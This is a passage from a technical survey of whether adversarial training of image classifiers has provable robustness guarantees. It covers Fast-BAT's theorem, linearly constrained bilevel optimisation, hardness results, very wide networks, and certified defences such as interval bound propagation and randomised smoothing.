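for some μ > 0. The all-zero network violates it whenever some other weights give a lower loss. The lowest loss L\* must also be small, which depends on whether the network can fit the attacked images.

A low loss under the linearised attack does not guarantee a low loss under the worst attack. In the example with ℓ = θδ − δ², the objective has its global minimum of zero at θ = 1, but the perturbation δ = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. Adding Fast-BAT's warm-up step does not help, because the second step then moves the perturbation back to zero. A guarantee requires a small linearisation error γ, since the worst loss can exceed the loss at the linear model's maximum by up to 2γ. It also requires the attack to come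 close to that maximum.

The next step, from loss to classification error, requires the average worst-case loss to be below ln 2, because the error is at most the average cross-entropy divided by ln 2. Finally, a result about training images extends to new images only if the gap in robust error between the two is bounded. Robust overfitting shows that this gap can grow during training.

Together, these conditions would give

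$$\text{robust test error}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\ln 2}\Big(L^*+\frac{\|\nabla L\|_2^2}{2\mu}+2\bar\gamma+\bar r\Big)+\Delta.$$

Here $\bar\gamma$ is the average linearisation error, $\bar r$ is the average predicted rise in loss that the attack misses by stopping short of the linear model's maximum, and Δ is the gap between training and test images. Suppose L\* is 0.1, the gradient term is 0.05, $\bar r$ is zero, Δ is 0.1, and $\bar\gamma$ is 0.1, which is about what Qin and colleagues measured in networks trained with four or more PGD steps. The bound on robust error is then about 61%, a weak guarantee even with these favourable values.

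A bound on robust error would also bound the error under PGD. Fast-BAT's theorem bounds only the average of ‖∇L‖² over the training run, whereas early stopping selects one checkpoint by its robust accuracy. The theorem therefore bounds neither robust error nor accuracy under PGD. The claim in the paper's abstract that Fast-BAT "effectively defends" against PGD rests entirely on experiments.

### Linear models come much closer

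For a linear classifier, several of these gaps disappear, because FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation and the worst-case loss depends on the weights only through the ordinary margin and the norm ‖w‖₁. For losses that are smooth, convex and non-increasing in the margin, *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this to replace the norm in the loss with a new variable t, constrained to be at least ‖w‖₁. The non-smooth norm then appears only in the constraint, and the objective is smooth and jointly convex in w and t.

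Projected gradient descent on the weights then brings the worst-case loss to within a constant times 1/k of its minimum after k iterations. The guarantee applies to the loss itself because every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, and it needs no error term for a weak attack because the attack is exact. The steps that extend it to classification error and to new data are the same as before. A deep network has neither an exact attack nor a convex loss, so this guarantee does not cover it.

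### Strongly convex attack problems with linear constraints

Later work on bi-level optimisation drops the assumption that the objective is smooth. *Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2023), which shares four authors with the Fast-BAT paper, shows that the upper-level objective is generally not differentiable when the lower level has linear constraints. In its example, the lower-level solution equals x when x is above √(3/5) and stays at √(3/5) when x is smaller, so it has a kink at x = √(3/5).

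Their remedy adds a small random linear term $q^{\top}\delta$ to the attack objective. As in Fast-BAT, the kinks come from active constraints whose multiplier is zero. For any given weights, drawing $q$ from a continuous distribution avoids such constraints with probability one. The outer objective is then differentiable at those weights, although it can still have kinks elsewhere.

The theory assumes that the lower-level problem is strongly convex in δ, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive constant in every direction. The true attack problem for a ReLU network is not strongly convex, because the attacker minimises negative cross-entropy, which is concave in δ within each linear piece. Fast-BAT's linearised problem is strongly convex with constant λ, and a box always meets the paper's condition on the constraints. The theory also requires the lower-level objective to be twice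 continuously differentiable in the weights and the perturbation together. A network with smooth activations meets this requirement, but a ReLU network fails it even in the linearised problem, because the input gradient at z jumps as the weights change.

Khanduri and colleagues prove finite-time rates for their stochastic algorithm only if the upper-level objective is convex or weakly convex, which means that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. Linearised adversarial training can violate this assumption. With the loss ℓ = θδ from above, the slope of the objective jumps from 2 down to 1 at θ = 1, and adding a quadratic cannot remove the jump. Without the assumption, they prove convergence of the deterministic version only in the limit of infinitely many iterations.

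*A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* removes the weak-convexity assumption, which it describes as uncheckable. Its algorithm draws a new q at every iteration, rather than once, and minimises the objective averaged over q. In the same example, if q is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope of the averaged objective falls continuously from 1.8 at θ = 0.9 to 1 at θ = 1.1.

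The averaged objective can differ from the original by up to a gradient bound times ‖q‖, divided by the strong-convexity constant. For Fast-BAT's λ at ε = 8/255, dividing by this constant multiplies the effect of the noise by about 20, so q has to be very small to keep the two objectives close.

The algorithm also computes each gradient at a random point between the old and new weights. Its guarantee concerns Goldstein stationarity, which holds if some weighted average of the gradients within a given radius of the weights has length at most a given tolerance. This is a weak condition. For example, the function |x| has gradient 1 at x = 0.05, but a radius of 0.1 includes points with gradient −1, and the two average to zero. The number of iterations grows in proportion to the inverse radius and, up to logarithmic factors, to the fourth power of the inverse tolerance, so halving the tolerance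 takes about 16 times as many iterations. Applying the result to the original objective requires additional assumptions.

*First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* gives a method that avoids second derivatives. With equality constraints, the method reaches a point with a small gradient, but with inequality constraints, such as those of the box, it guarantees only Goldstein stationarity. The number of gradient computations is then proportional to the number of upper-level variables, so a network with ten million weights adds a factor of ten million. A variant without this factor needs exact, bounded multipliers for the lower-level constraints. The paper on the doubly stochastic method describes this requirement as unrealistic in practice, but Fast-BAT's linearised problem gives the multipliers in closed form, and they are bounded if the input gradients are.

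*A Single-Loop First-Order Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also assumes strong convexity at the lower level. It replaces the nested problem with a single one that penalises suboptimal lower-level answers, and proves that the new problem's values and derivatives stay close to those of the original. All these results can apply to the linearised attack problem under suitable smoothness conditions, but none of them limits how much worse the real attack can be than the linearised one.

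### Non-convex attack problems

Two papers from 2025 allow the lower-level problem to be non-convex, as it is in real attacks, but each gives up something else that adversarial training needs.

Jiang, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level*, keep the constraints. They cover the constraint set with a grid of k points and compare the lower-level objective at all of them, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. When the lower-level variable has m dimensions, the part of their error bound that depends on the grid is proportional to $k^{-1/m}$, so halving it takes $2^m$ times as many points. For a CIFAR-10 image with m = 3,072, that is a factor of about $10^{925}$. The method suits problems where m is small, such as choosing weights for a few tens of models.

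Abolfazli and colleagues handle high dimensions but not constraints. They assume a twice continuously differentiable lower-level objective and require only a zero gradient at the lower level, a condition that weak attacks can also satisfy. They give adversarial training as an application but omit the box constraint on the perturbation. Inside a box, the strongest attack usually has many coordinates at the edge, where the slope is not zero. For example, if ℓ = θδ with θ ≠ 0, the worst perturbation in the interval is an endpoint, but no perturbation satisfies the zero-gradient condition because the gradient in δ is always θ.

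### What hardness results rule out

There is reason to doubt that a fully general guarantee exists. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) studies smooth objectives that are non-convex for the minimiser and non-concave for the maximiser, under linear constraints. It shows that approximate local min-max points, where neither player can gain much by a small move, always exist if the approximation is loose enough, but that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and its hardest problems have no known efficient algorithm.

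They also proved, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that in the worst case any method that only queries values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, the inverse accuracy and the two constants that limit the function and its gradient.

Under standard assumptions, these results rule out an efficient method whose proof uses only smoothness and linear constraints that can tie the two players' choices together. They do not show that adversarial training is hard on CIFAR-10, because they concern worst-case functions and rely on such constraints, whereas the attacker's box does not depend on the weights. A local min-max point also differs from a bi-level solution, in which the attacker responds with the best perturbation anywhere in the box.

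The attacker's problem is hard even on its own. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Finding an allowed perturbation that gives a chosen wrong class the higher score is a problem of this form, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve the lower-level problem exactly for every ReLU network.

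For general Lipschitz functions, which may have kinks anywhere, no gradient-based method can guarantee reaching an approximate stationary point in the usual sense within a finite number of steps. This impossibility result is the stated reason that the doubly stochastic method settles for Goldstein stationarity. The impossibility result does not apply to functions with more structure, such as weakly convex ones.

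### Very wide networks

For multi-step training, the results closest to a guarantee against PGD concern extremely wide networks. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that the weights of such a network barely move during training. The network's output is then almost linear in the weights, so a loss that is convex in the output is almost convex in the weights too.

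This allows an argument from online learning. Let δₜ stand for the perturbations that the attack returns at update t, whatever the attack is. Gradient descent on a sequence of nearly convex losses does almost as well, on average, as the best fixed weights θ near the start, which gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\theta_t,\delta_t)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\theta,\delta_t)+\eta\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal C}\ \ell(\theta,\delta)+\eta$$

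for a small η, with each loss averaged over the training images. The last step holds because no perturbation can cause more than the maximum loss. If some network near the start is robust, training must therefore reach a low loss under its own attack. With PGD as the attack, this is a real statement about PGD loss, and it does not require PGD to find the maximum.

The result is limited because the same inequality holds for a single-step attack, and a collapsed network also has a low loss under the single-step attack used to train it. We can therefore conclude that a network is robust to every perturbation in the box only if we assume that the training attack is nearly optimal. The bound also applies only to training images.

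The original theorem requires a width and running time exponential in the input dimension, and an unusual activation function, to ensure that a robust network exists near the initial weights. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind Fast-BAT, reduced the width and running time to polynomials. Their result covers two-layer ReLU networks when the training inputs are far enough apart relative to the perturbation size. Neither theorem covers an 18-layer residual network trained for 20 epochs, whose weights move far from their initial values.

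### What certified defences prove instead

The guarantees of certified defences do not depend on whether training converges. For a trained network and a single image, these defences prove that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Liang and colleagues explain that attacks can overestimate robust accuracy, whereas certification methods based on upper bounds underestimate it.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest such method. It starts with the interval of allowed values for each pixel and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each activation. If the resulting lower bound on the correct class's margin over every other class is positive, the image is certified for the whole box.

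The bounds are loose because the method forgets how activations depend on each other. Suppose the correct class leads by

$$0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t),\qquad -1\le t\le 1.$$

The true minimum of this margin is 0.5, at t = −1. Interval arithmetic returns a lower bound of −0.5 because it allows the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 1, although no single t produces both values. It therefore cannot certify the image, even though the image is robust. Such errors accumulate in a deep network, so certified training has to push the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

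This restriction lowers accuracy. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2024) combined interval bounds with adversarial training and then used a more exact verifier on the finished network. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified about 35% of test images and had about 53% clean accuracy. In the Fast-BAT experiments, a network trained with seven-step PGD had 81.43% clean accuracy and 47.05% accuracy under AutoAttack. But the 35% is a lower bound on the first network's robust accuracy and the 47.05% is an upper bound on the second's, so the PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy could be above or below 35%.

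Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, changes the classifier instead. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and returns the most common prediction. If the top class has probability at least p > 1/2 under this noise, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

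$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This holds for any underlying network, however large. Because one has to estimate p from samples, each certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

A Euclidean guarantee is a poor fit for the box. To cover all perturbations of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, R would have to be 1.74, the distance from the centre of the box to a corner. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on p is 0.99993, which gives R = 3.81σ. So σ would have to be at least 0.46 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the network would have to classify images correctly almost every time with that much noise added.

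On ImageNet, Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% of test images for a Euclidean radius of 0.5. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, a ball of that radius contains the whole box only up to ε ≈ 0.33/255. This is a sixth of the 2/255 at which Fast-AT and Fast-BAT have reported accuracies of about 43% to 45% under PGD. The guarantee applies to a smaller region, but it covers every perturbation in it, including those that PGD would miss.
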